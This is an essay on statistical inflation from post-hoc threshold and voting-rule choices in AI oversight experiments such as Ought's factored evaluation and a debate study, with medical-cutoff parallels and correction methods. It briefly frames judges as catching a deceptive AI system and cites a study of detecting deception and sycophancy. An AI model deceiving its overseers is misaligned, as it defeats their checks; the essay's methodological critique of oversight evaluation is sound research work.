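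The depth-0 column shows that high precision can mean little after a search like this. These judges had no evidence. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when asked to guess, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. Yet the search found a setting with perfect precision, because that setting accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Two claims picked at random would both be true about 24% of the time.

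The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 arguments, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49. Removing the two extra arguments, one for a true claim and one for a false claim, would make little difference to accuracy, which would be between 63% and 67% at depth 1. But it could affect whether depth 1 met Ought's requirement of more than 80% precision. If the extra true claim was accepted at depth 1 and the extra false one was not, removing both would lower precision from 9 in 11 to 8 in 10, which is exactly 80% and so falls short of the requirement.

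In the table, the depth-2 procedure got 34 verdicts right and the depth-1 procedure got 33. That difference does not show that depth 2 is better, and Ought does not claim that it is. Some depth-2 judges also saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of supporting quotes.

### The same judgments at other settings

Ought also reported how depth 2 performed at three other settings. The numbers of accepted claims below follow from the rates it published.

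| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the last setting is barely better than ignoring the judges. The middle setting is probably closest to what a careful researcher would have chosen in advance. It roughly means that three-quarters of the judges must think each step more likely true than false. It is ten percentage points less accurate than the best depth-2 setting, and it accepts eight false claims instead of one.

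Accuracy can also hide large differences between settings. Ought mentions that at the 25th percentile, nine arguments for false claims had a step with a combined credence below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim. Rejecting just those ten would give an accuracy of 65%, close to the 67% in the first row. But this rule would accept 16 of the 25 false claims, whereas the first row accepts one. That difference would matter a great deal to someone using judges to catch a deceptive AI system.

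The settings also affect which mistakes researchers study. To find out why the procedure failed, Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold and examined nine false claims it counted as accepted (the published rates imply eight) and 12 true claims that were rejected. In eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, an expert used quotes calling a film's characters "kids" and "brats" to support the false claim that the film was about high-school activists. The review made clear that the characters were older, but no short quote from it did. At the 1st percentile and a 29% threshold, the procedure would have rejected all but one of the false claims, and the same analysis would have been mostly about true claims rejected because a single judge doubted them.

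Combining more judges corrects only mistakes that the judges make independently. If no short quote can expose a flaw, most judges will miss it, and no percentile of their probabilities can reveal a flaw that none of them saw. Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations as well as choose quotes, which addresses the cause directly.

### What Ought had planned

Ought called its analysis exploratory and described performance as "brittle". In an appendix section headed "Pre-register the experiment", it wrote, "We chose ensembling percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data." The section also lists the uneven number of judgments per step and small changes to the judges' instructions during data collection.

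Ought had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but the write-up does not give the number. Ought abandoned that threshold because the new experiment was too different for the comparison to be useful. This reason is plausible, since judges in the 2019 experiments chose between two rival answers, and a threshold suited to that task might be of little use when judges rate a single statement. But Ought would have known about the new design before collecting any data. It could have chosen a new threshold then, or reported the result at the old threshold alongside the others.

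A separate calculation is needed to estimate how much of the 69% would remain after correcting for the search. Ought's better evidence is that depths 1 and 2 beat depth 0 across a range of settings, so the advantage does not depend on one lucky combination. However, Ought's map of all the settings shows that few of them give high precision or high accuracy. There are about 10,000 combinations of whole-number percentiles and thresholds, though many give identical verdicts.

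A second experiment with fixed settings would have settled the question, but Ought had stopped this work at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up.

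### Voting between two answers

Researchers can avoid the threshold by asking judges to choose between two opposing statements. A majority vote among an odd number of judges then always produces a verdict. Carro and colleagues did this with debates about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computing. Judges picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again.

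The researchers combined these answers in groups of three, first by majority vote and then by a weighted vote in which more confident judges counted for more. They took the weighting from Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, a method for getting several language models to agree on an answer. The group's answer is

arg max over *a* of Σᵢ *f*(*pᵢ*) · 1(*aᵢ* = *a*)

where *aᵢ* is judge *i*'s answer, *pᵢ* is that judge's confidence, and the last term is 1 if the judge chose answer *a* and 0 otherwise. In words, add up the weights behind each answer and take the larger total. If one judge picks the first statement with a confidence of 90 and two pick the second with a confidence of 40 each, the first statement wins by 90 to 80, although it would lose a majority vote.

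The function *f* adjusts each judge's confidence before the count. Chen and colleagues used an adjustment partly because it gave slightly better results, although they found that unadjusted weights and simple majorities also worked well. Carro and colleagues adjusted confidence for AI judges but not for human judges. A weighted vote has no threshold, but the analyst still has to choose whether to adjust the confidence.

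These are the human results, with p-values corrected for multiple tests:

| Rule | Units scored | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges, debate experiment | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Weighted vote | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Weighted voting had the highest accuracy, which Carro and colleagues highlight in their abstract. But its 65.3% is 47 of 72 groups, and the other rule's 62.5% is 45. The two rules differ by two groups both before and after the debate, so the gain from debate is the same under both. Even if the rules disagreed on only those two groups, a paired test of the difference would give p = 0.5.

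Some independent evidence suggests that confidence could be useful. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75. This supports trying a weighted vote again on new judges, but it does not show that weighting helped here.

### Why voting makes the gain look larger

Of the 216 people in the 72 groups, 43 switched to the correct answer after reading the debate and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. Voting raised that gain to 19 points. The 16-point gain in the first row comes from a different set of people than the other two rows, so the difference between 16 and 19 doesn't measure the effect of voting.

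Most of the difference comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is higher than *p* when *p* is above 50% and lower when *p* is below 50%. If individual accuracy rises from 46% to 59%, majority accuracy rises from 44% to 63%, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues observed. Voting made the judges look less accurate before the debate and more accurate afterwards, which enlarged the gain.

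Comparing accuracy after the debate is a better way to decide whether voting is worth using. In this example, voting is about four points more accurate than a single judge but uses three times the resources.

### Were the voting rules fixed in advance?

Neither the main text nor the appendix on human judges mentions a registered plan. The researchers did calculate beforehand that they needed at least 200 participants across five experimental conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs. Voting was not one of those conditions. The paper discloses that the voting results come from a reanalysis of data from three of the experiments, using artificial groups of people who had read the same debate.

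The researchers may have intended to do this all along, but readers cannot tell. The researchers also chose how to form the groups. The three experiments had about 320 participants, so roughly a third of the eligible voters were in no group. In exactly half the groups, most members began with the correct general belief about the topic, which suggests that the researchers arranged the groups for balance. Assigning people to groups differently would have given somewhat different accuracies. The simplest check would be to form the groups at random thousands of times and report the range of accuracies.

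The exclusions leave similar room for choice. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed those who failed an attention check or finished in "a short time", but the paper gives no cut-off for this. They also removed some participants at random where too many held the same prior belief.

### How the researchers corrected for multiple tests

Carro and colleagues handled multiple testing more carefully than the voting groups. They used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If an adjusted p-value would be smaller than the one before it, the method raises it to match. The comparison of voting rules for AI judges, for instance, involved eleven tests. The difference between majority voting and open discussion had an uncorrected p-value of 0.020, the sixth smallest, so it was multiplied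 by six to give 0.12, which was no longer significant.

The main finding about human judges remained statistically significant after a similar correction. In the debate experiment, 19 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The corrected p-value is 0.028. The apparent gain from debate among people who were about to discuss it with other judges, from 52.0% to 63.0%, was not significant after correction (p = 0.118).

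Debate, majority voting and weighted voting all have the same corrected p-value, probably because of the rule that adjusted values cannot decrease. They are not three separate confirmations, because the two voting rules use the same 72 groups and some of the people in those groups came from the debate experiment. For human judges, the paper gives only corrected p-values and does not list the tests it corrected together, so a reader cannot redo the correction with a different set of tests.

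No correction can account for rules that researchers considered but did not report, and the choice of rule can change the direction of an effect. When Carro and colleagues used panels of seven AI judges, debate raised accuracy from 52.5% to 56.3% under majority voting. Under weighted voting on the same judges' answers, debate lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 62.1%.

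## How much a threshold chosen afterwards inflates the result

If judges cannot tell true claims from false ones, Youden's J averages zero at any threshold fixed in advance. The best J over all thresholds averages more than zero, because the researcher keeps whichever threshold happened to give the highest J. For these judges, the inflation depends almost entirely on the number of claims in the experiment.

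### The best threshold for judges with no ability

Suppose an experiment has two true claims (T) and two false ones (F), and the judges' combined credences are pure noise. Ranking the claims from highest credence to lowest then gives one of six equally likely orders of T and F. One researcher decides beforehand to accept the top two claims, while another tries every threshold and reports the best result.

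| Order | J, accepting the top two | Best J over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| TTFF | 1 | 1 |
| TFTF | 0 | 0.5 |
| TFFT | 0 | 0.5 |
| FTTF | 0 | 0.5 |
| FTFT | 0 | 0 |
| FFTT | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.42 |

The second researcher never reports a negative J, because a threshold high enough to reject everything gives a J of zero.

The best J over all thresholds is the one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. Bradley (2013), in *ROC curve equivalence using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, describes it using the ROC curve, which plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the threshold moves. The statistic is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal line expected from random guessing.

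Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, use a random walk to derive an exact formula for how large the best J gets by chance when there are equal numbers of true and false claims. With *n* claims of each kind, the walk follows the ranking down from the highest credence, moving one step up for each true claim and one step down for each false claim. It starts and ends at zero, and if its highest point is *k*, the best J is *k*/*n*.

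When the judges have no ability, all such walks are equally likely, so the problem is to count the walks that reach height *k*. Take one of them and flip every step after it first reaches *k*, turning ups into downs and downs into ups. The flipped walk ends at 2*k* instead of zero. Every walk that ends at 2*k* comes from exactly one original walk in this way, so there are equally many of each. A walk that ends at 2*k* has *n* + *k* steps up and *n* − *k* steps down, which gives

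P(best J ≥ *k*/*n*) = C(2*n*, *n* + *k*) / C(2*n*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For large samples this is close to exp(−*k*²/*n*). With *n* true claims and *m* false ones, the general approximation is

P(best J > *d*) ≈ exp(−2*Nd*²), where *N* = *nm*/(*n* + *m*)

*One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) uses the same *N* for the two-sided statistic. *N* acts as an effective sample size and equals *n*/2 when the groups are equal in size.

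If a quantity is never negative, its average is the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding each value *d*. For this formula, that area is ½√(π/(2*N*)).

| Claims of each kind | Average best J (approximate) | Average best J (exact) | Accuracy at the exact average | J exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 54% | 0.17 |
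| 400 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 |

With 25 claims of each kind, a researcher who searches for the best threshold will measure an average accuracy of 58% for useless judges, and more than 67% one time in twenty. Halving the inflation takes four times as many claims, as does halving the ordinary sampling error of J. For large samples, the average inflation in J is about 1.25 times the standard error that J would have at a fixed threshold accepting half the claims.

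Collecting more judgments on the same claims does not help, because *N* counts claims. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in its film-review experiment, but they covered about 50 claims, so *N* is only about 12.

### Recalculating Ought's results

When researchers fix the threshold in advance, they can use Fisher's exact test. Given the number of accepted claims, it gives the probability that a random selection of that size would include at least as many true ones. In the earlier ten-claim example, a threshold of 65% accepted three claims, all true. Of the 120 ways to choose three claims from ten, four include only true claims, so p = 4/120, or 0.033.

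If the researcher found the 65% threshold by searching, the test has to count every ranking that would have produced a J at least as high at some threshold. There are 210 ways to order four true and six false claims, and ten of them reach a J of 0.75 or more. The p-value rises to 10/210, or 0.048.

The same correction works on a published table when the original ranking is unavailable. In a closely related use for medical tests, Gail and Green (1976) calculated how small a weighted count of errors could become by chance at the best cutoff. They also showed that, with suitable weights, this minimum count is equivalent to the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Readers could then assess a published diagnostic test even if they suspected that the researchers had picked the cutoff after seeing the data.

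Ought chose its settings after looking at the data and published the resulting counts without p-values. The p-values below are new calculations from those counts.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| J | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| p if the threshold had been fixed in advance | 0.24 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
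| p after a search for the best J | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

For depth 2, *N* is 24 × 25/49, or 12.2, and J is 0.377, so the corrected p-value is exp(−2 × 12.2 × 0.377²), or about 0.03. Correcting for the threshold search makes the evidence at depth 2 much weaker, but the p-value is still below the usual 0.05 cutoff, while the p-value for depth 1 no longer is.

The formula behind these corrected p-values is a large-sample approximation. An exact count of rankings gives 0.025 for depth 2 and 0.11 for depth 1. Both methods assume that no two claims have the same combined credence. Ties would leave fewer distinct thresholds to try, so the true p-values could be somewhat lower. Both methods also assume that, if the judges had no ability, true and false claims would be equally likely to rank highly. That assumption could fail under the near-veto at depth 2 if one kind of claim attracted more judgments.

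A larger complication is that Ought searched for the highest recall at a precision above 80%, not for the best J. Many rankings with a high J would fail that requirement, so a good result is less likely to arise by chance under Ought's rule. If the judges were useless, the probability that the rule would accept at least ten true claims at depth 2, at some threshold, would be about 0.008. For nine true claims at depth 1 it would be about 0.016, almost the same as with a fixed threshold. Nine true claims and two false ones only just meet the precision requirement, so searching for a threshold adds very little to the probability.

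These lower figures are right if Ought chose its rule before seeing the results. That is plausible given its stated preference for avoiding false acceptances, but Ought does not say when it settled on a minimum precision of 80%. The choice matters a great deal at depth 1, where precision was 82% and a minimum of 85% would have ruled out the setting Ought reported. If Ought would have been willing to report a high J reached in some other way, the higher figures are closer to the truth. If we correct only for the threshold search, the p-value is between 0.008 and 0.03 for depth 2 and between 0.016 and 0.13 for depth 1.

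### Searching over percentiles as well

Ought also searched over the aggregation percentile, which can change how the claims are ranked, whereas changing the threshold only moves the cut-off along a fixed ranking. For example, a claim that one judge strongly doubts may rank near the bottom at the 1st percentile and near the top at the 50th. Each new ranking gives true claims another chance to rank highest by luck, and the formulas above cover only one ranking.

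Nearby settings give nearly the same verdicts, so the roughly 10,000 combinations of whole-number settings amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent chances. With 49 claims, varying the threshold at any one percentile can produce at most 50 different sets of verdicts. At depth 2, raising the threshold from 23% to 29% at the 1st percentile removed one true claim from the accepted group and changed nothing else, so those seven whole-number thresholds gave only two different sets of verdicts.

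Nearby percentiles also produce similar rankings. In the earlier example with four judges, going from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the combined credence only from 10.3% to 10.6%. Rankings from distant percentiles are less similar. If four judges gave independent credences spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the correlation would be 0.61 between the lowest and second-lowest credences, and 0.25 between the lowest and highest.

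Searching over percentiles might therefore be equivalent to two or three independent chances at a low p-value, or more where steps have many judges. This is a guess, but anyone could calculate a proper figure from Ought's published data. Three independent chances would raise the p-value to between 0.02 and 0.09 for depth 2, and to between 0.05 and 0.34 for depth 1. The depth 2 result remains suggestive evidence that judges who each see one step can tell some true claims from false ones, while the depth 1 result on its own is weak evidence.

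The depth-0 result counts in Ought's favor. Depth-0 judges saw no evidence, so they served as a control group for the search. Ought applied the same rule to their credences. Each claim had about 17 judgments, which gave the search more distinct percentiles to try, but the best setting accepted only two true claims. If the search were powerful enough to accept ten true claims from noise alone, it would probably have accepted more than two here. However, this is only one trial, and a search that usually accepts more could have accepted only two by chance.

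### Comparing depths fitted separately

Ought fitted the settings separately at each depth, which makes the depths harder to compare. Each J in the table reflects both real ability and inflation, and the inflation varies by chance from one depth to another. Suppose the judges at two depths had no ability, and a researcher found the best threshold for each. With 25 claims of each kind, the difference between the two best Js would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is larger than the observed gap of 0.09 between depths 1 and 2.

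The average inflation can also differ between depths. More judges per step give the search more distinct percentiles to try, and a depth-2 verdict depends on the weakest of several steps, while a depth-1 verdict depends on only one. If a researcher fitted a threshold to each depth separately, part of the difference in their results could come from unequal inflation.

Krzanowski and Hand (2011), in *Testing the difference between two Kolmogorov-Smirnov values*, note that people often compare two classifiers informally by subtracting one Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic from the other, but the standard theory offers no easy significance test for the difference. Bradley cautions that the statistic tests whether a classifier beats random labelling, and needs modification before it can be used to compare two classifiers.

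### Cutoffs in cancer research

Medical researchers have studied this problem more than anyone else, because they often have to turn a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no result. Polley and Dignam (2021) suggest that a lack of reproducible cutoffs may be one reason few biomarkers reported in journals reach wider clinical use.

Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) examined a common practice in cancer research in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Researchers measured a marker in patients' tumours and tried each observed value as a cutoff between "high" and "low". They compared the survival of the two groups at each cutoff and reported the cutoff with the smallest p-value. Altman (1998) restated the main results in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*. The practice produces false positives about 40% of the time instead of 5%, and a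 reported p-value of 0.002 is equivalent to about 0.05 after accounting for the search over cutoffs.

Altman looked quickly through a few recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer* and found three papers that had searched for the best cutoff, or probably had. One reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two breast cancer markers, which he corrected to 0.29 and 0.06. The researchers had then entered both markers, split at their best cutoffs, into a larger model with established risk factors, and concluded that the second marker was the strongest predictor. Altman objected that the established factors had not had the benefit of such a search.

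Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, tested how often searching for the best cutoff produces a false positive. They took measurements from 109 women with breast cancer of the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA, and shuffled these values among the patients at random, which removed any real connection with survival. They then searched for the best cutoff, and repeated the process a hundred times. The search found a "significant" cutoff in 44 of the hundred shuffled datasets. It also exaggerated the size of the effect. None of the hundred estimates was near zero, the true value, and 39 of the hundred 95% confidence intervals excluded zero when only about five should have.

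They then applied a correction to the smallest p-value:

p(corrected) = φ(*z*)(*z* − 1/*z*) ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(*z*)/*z*

Here *z* is the normal score that matches the smallest two-sided p-value, φ is the height of the normal curve at that score, and ε is the share of values at each extreme that the researcher excludes as cutoffs. With ε at 10%, the correction reduced the number of significant results from 44 to five. In the original, unshuffled data, it raised the p-value from 0.007 to 0.123, so the result was no longer significant.

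The same formula can check the recalculation of Ought's results, because it starts from a different statistic. With ε again at 10%, Ought's counts give two-sided p-values of about 0.04 for depth 2 and 0.21 for depth 1. These should be somewhat higher than the one-sided values of 0.03 and 0.13, and they lead to the same conclusion about each depth.

### When the test does work

If the judges in an oversight experiment have some real ability, the formula for useless judges overstates the inflation. When a test works well, most thresholds are clearly worse than the best one, so only a few are close enough to score highest by chance.

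Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) measured this inflation by simulation in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*. Sensitivity is the share of ill people that a test detects, which corresponds to the share of true claims accepted. Specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. When both were really 84%, choosing the cutoff that maximized J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) raised the estimates of both to about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. This inflated J by about 0.12 and 0.04, respectively. For a test that can't tell ill people from healthy ones, with half the people ill, the exact formula gives inflation of 0.17 and 0.08 at the same study sizes.

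These simulations depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed, although Leeflang and colleagues found that the distribution made little difference. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) used data from real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The questionnaire, known as the PHQ-9, adds up the answers to nine questions about symptoms. The researchers combined data from 100 studies covering 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated the whole dataset as the population. The best cutoff in it was a score of 8 or more, with 80.4% sensitivity and 82.0% specificity.

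They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose the cutoff with the highest J in each sample. The last column below is the sum of the errors in sensitivity and specificity.

| People per sample | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity overstated by | J overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.070 |
| 200 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points | 0.046 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points | 0.022 |
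| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points | 0.012 |

When the researchers used the preset cutoff of 8 in the same samples, the average error was less than one point at every sample size. Because the people and their answers were the same, the search for a cutoff caused the inflation.

Sensitivity was inflated more than specificity because only about a tenth of the people were depressed. A sample of 100 had around ten cases, so moving the cutoff to catch one more raised sensitivity by about ten points while barely lowering specificity. Recall could be inflated in the same way in an oversight experiment with few true claims, even if it had hundreds of claims in total.

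The inflation also fell faster with sample size than the formula for judges with no ability predicts. A tenfold increase in sample size cut it to about a sixth, rather than about a third. As the samples grew, fewer of the poor cutoffs could score highest by chance.

Individual samples were much less reliable than these averages suggest. In samples of 100 people, the "best" cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 and matched the correct value of 8 only 17% of the time. Even in samples of 1,000, it ranged from 5 to 11. The 100 original studies had a median of 194 participants, and their best cutoffs ranged from 3 to 18.

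Levis and colleagues note that many researchers take such variation to mean that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. They cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, 76% of which found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. The resampling shows that cutoffs can vary this widely by chance even when every sample comes from the same population.

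The same caution applies to Ought's best settings, which differed widely between the three depths. With 49 claims and two settings to search, such differences would be unsurprising even if the same settings were really best at every depth.

### How much of Ought's 69% remains

These results allow a rough correction to Ought's best accuracy. In an experiment with about 25 true and 25 false claims, choosing the threshold with the highest J would inflate J by 0.16 on average if the judges had no ability. The simulations by Leeflang and colleagues suggest an inflation of about 0.12 for a much better test in a sample of 40. Subtracting these amounts from the depth-2 J of 0.38 leaves 0.22 to 0.26. With nearly equal numbers of true and false claims, that corresponds to an accuracy of 61% to 63%, down from 69%.

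The correction could be too large or too small. Ought's precision requirement restricted the threshold search more than maximizing J would have, so the inflation may be smaller. The correction also leaves out the search over percentiles, which would make the inflation larger. Sampling error for 49 claims is six or seven points, about as large as the correction. An accuracy in the low 60s would still be consistent with the 59% that Ought reported at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, the least unusual of its published settings.

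## Ways to choose a threshold without inflating the result

A threshold inflates the result when researchers choose it and score it on the same claims. They can avoid this by choosing it without those claims, by correcting for the search over thresholds, or by using a measure that needs no threshold. Each option has drawbacks, which are serious in a study as small as Ought's, with 49 arguments.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of mistakes

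Suppose accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, accepting it has an expected loss of 9(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p*. Accepting is better when 9(1 − *p*) < *p*, or when *p* is above 90%. In general, if accepting a false claim is *c* times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + 1), which is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad.

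This method uses no data, so it cannot inflate anything. The same costs also show whether the judges are worth consulting. Here they are applied to Ought's depth-2 results:

| Rule | False acceptances | Wrong rejections | Cost at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, 23% threshold | 1 | 14 | 23 |
| 25th percentile, 50% threshold | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| 50th percentile, 75% threshold | 4 | 18 | 54 |
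| Reject every claim | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Even the best setting from the search barely beats rejecting everything. Someone with these costs would gain almost nothing from the judges.

The 90% rule works only if the combined credence is calibrated, meaning about 90% of the claims given a credence of 90% are true. A low percentile usually isn't calibrated, because it reflects the most sceptical judges rather than the group's best estimate. If seven judges' credences scatter around 90%, one of them could easily be 60%, which would put the 1st percentile close to 60%. In Ought's data, ten of the 11 claims that passed the 23% threshold at the 1st percentile were true. A 90% threshold at that percentile would have required nearly every judge to put every step above 90%, so it would probably have rejected almost every claim.

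Long arguments create an error in the opposite direction. An argument that needs four independent steps, each 90% likely to hold, is only 66% likely to hold as a whole, even though its weakest step scores 90%. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Researchers can recalibrate combined credences by checking how often claims at each level turn out to be true. This requires separate data, and the resulting calibration may not hold for the data they want to analyze. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities detects deception, sycophancy and other alignment failures. Its probabilities were close to calibrated when they pooled all the benchmarks. Within individual benchmarks, however, its average probability differed from the actual failure rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points.

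### Choosing it in a pilot

Researchers can search freely for a threshold in a pilot study, provided they keep the pilot's claims out of the main study. A poor choice will give the judges a lower score than a better threshold would have, but it will not inflate their score.

A small pilot often leads to a poor choice of threshold. When Levis and colleagues drew samples of 100 people from their depression data, the best-looking cutoff was within one point of the right one only 45% of the time. In samples of 1,000, it was within one point 79% of the time and exactly right 33% of the time.

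The pilot also has to resemble the main study. Ought abandoned the threshold based on its earlier work because the new experiment was too different. Piloting a few arguments in the new format would have been more useful than all of that work.

The best threshold can also depend on less obvious details, such as the number of judges and how experts establish the truth. If judges' credences are independent and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the lowest of four averages 20% and the lowest of eight averages 11%, so a near-veto threshold that suits four judges per step will be too strict for eight. Levis and colleagues note that the best cutoff on the depression questionnaire was 10 when studies checked it against semistructured interviews, but 8 against fully structured interviews, which lay people can carry out.

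### Splitting the data

Without a pilot, researchers can divide the claims at random, search for the best setting in one half, and score that setting once in the other. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting. They should keep all steps and versions of an argument in the same half. They should also register the split in advance, because trying several splits and keeping the best one would inflate the result.

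Splitting 49 arguments in half might leave 12 true and 13 false claims for the test. If Ought's depth-2 acceptance rates stayed the same, the judges would accept five of the true claims and at most one of the false ones. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.015 if they accept no false claims and p = 0.06 if they accept one, so a single claim would determine whether the result was significant. Precision would also be very uncertain. If five of six accepted claims were true, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to nearly 100%.

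Splitting the data is more practical when data are plentiful. Guo and colleagues had 15 to 40 ways of questioning their model on each benchmark. They used half of the items to choose the best specially worded question, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 splits. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The chosen questions scored a median of 0.006 higher than a generic one. Choosing and scoring on the same items would have overstated the result by 0.008, which is more than the gain itself.

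### Cross-validation with the search inside

Cross-validation lets every claim serve in the test without helping to choose its own threshold. For Ought's data it would work like this:

1. Set aside one argument.
2. Search the other 48 for the best percentile and threshold.
3. Apply that setting to the argument set aside, and record the verdict.
4. Repeat for all 49 arguments, then score the 49 verdicts.

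The threshold search has to be repeated for each split of the data. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) showed that error estimates can otherwise be too low. They generated datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 measurements of pure noise per sample. For each dataset, they used cross-validation to compare versions of a classifier and reported the lowest error rate. That rate averaged 37.8%, although the true rate was 50%, and it was below 30% in nearly a fifth of the datasets.

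Varma and Simon then used nested cross-validation, which put this procedure inside an outer loop that set aside one sample at a time. The average error estimate was 54.2%, slightly too high. They attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't be the full explanation, because training on more noise wouldn't bring the error below 50%. A likelier cause is that setting aside a sample leaves its class in a slight minority, which biases the classifier against that class. Ought's case needs only one loop, because a rule with a given percentile and threshold has nothing left to train.

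Cross-validation uses all the data, but it measures how well the search for a threshold performs, not how well any one threshold does. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* points out that the final figure averages error rates from different settings. With 49 arguments, the 49 searches might choose quite different thresholds, so researchers should list them. The verdicts also depend on largely the same data, so an ordinary p-value would be wrong.

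### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test gives a valid p-value after a search of any complexity. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied this kind of test for classifiers. The researcher keeps the judges' credences as they are, shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among the 49 arguments, and repeats the entire search, over every percentile and threshold and with the same rule for picking the winner. The best score from the shuffled data shows what the search can find when the labels mean nothing. After *M* shuffles, if *b* of them score at least as well as the real data, then

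p = (*b* + 1)/(*M* + 1)

The earlier count of 210 rankings of ten claims was a complete version of this test. For 24 true and 25 false claims there are about 63 trillion arrangements, so researchers sample them at random. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) used 200 shuffles and repeated all of its tuning in each one. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. Searching 49 arguments takes little computing, so 9,999 shuffles would be easy.

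The test is invalid if researchers keep the winning setting and repeat only the scoring, because that leaves out the search for the setting. It is also invalid if they shuffle labels among the 1,552 individual judgments at depth 2, because judgments on the same argument are not independent. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) shows that shuffling across dependent groups produces misleading p-values. If arguments for false claims attracted more judgments, researchers should shuffle only among arguments with similar numbers of judgments.

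Anyone could run this test on Ought's published data. The earlier estimate of 0.02 to 0.09 for depth 2 relied on a guess about how much the search over percentiles adds, and the test would replace that guess. The test would not give a corrected accuracy, because shuffling the data measures the inflation only for judges with no ability.

### Learn then Test

Sometimes researchers need to choose a threshold for later use and guarantee how it will perform. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible setting as a hypothesis to test. The user first chooses a maximum error rate α, such as 20% of accepted claims being false, and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. The steps are:

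1. List the candidate settings before looking at the labels.
2. For each one, count the accepted claims, *n*, and the false ones among them, *k*. Calculate the probability of *k* or fewer false claims if the true error rate were α. This is the p-value.
3. Correct for the number of settings, for example by dividing δ by that number.
4. Use any setting whose p-value passes, such as the one that accepts the most claims. If none passes, accept nothing.

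With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has a true error rate of at most α. Researchers can therefore choose among those settings using the same data. The method can tune two parameters at once, such as a percentile and a threshold. It assumes that the claims are independent draws from the same population as future claims.

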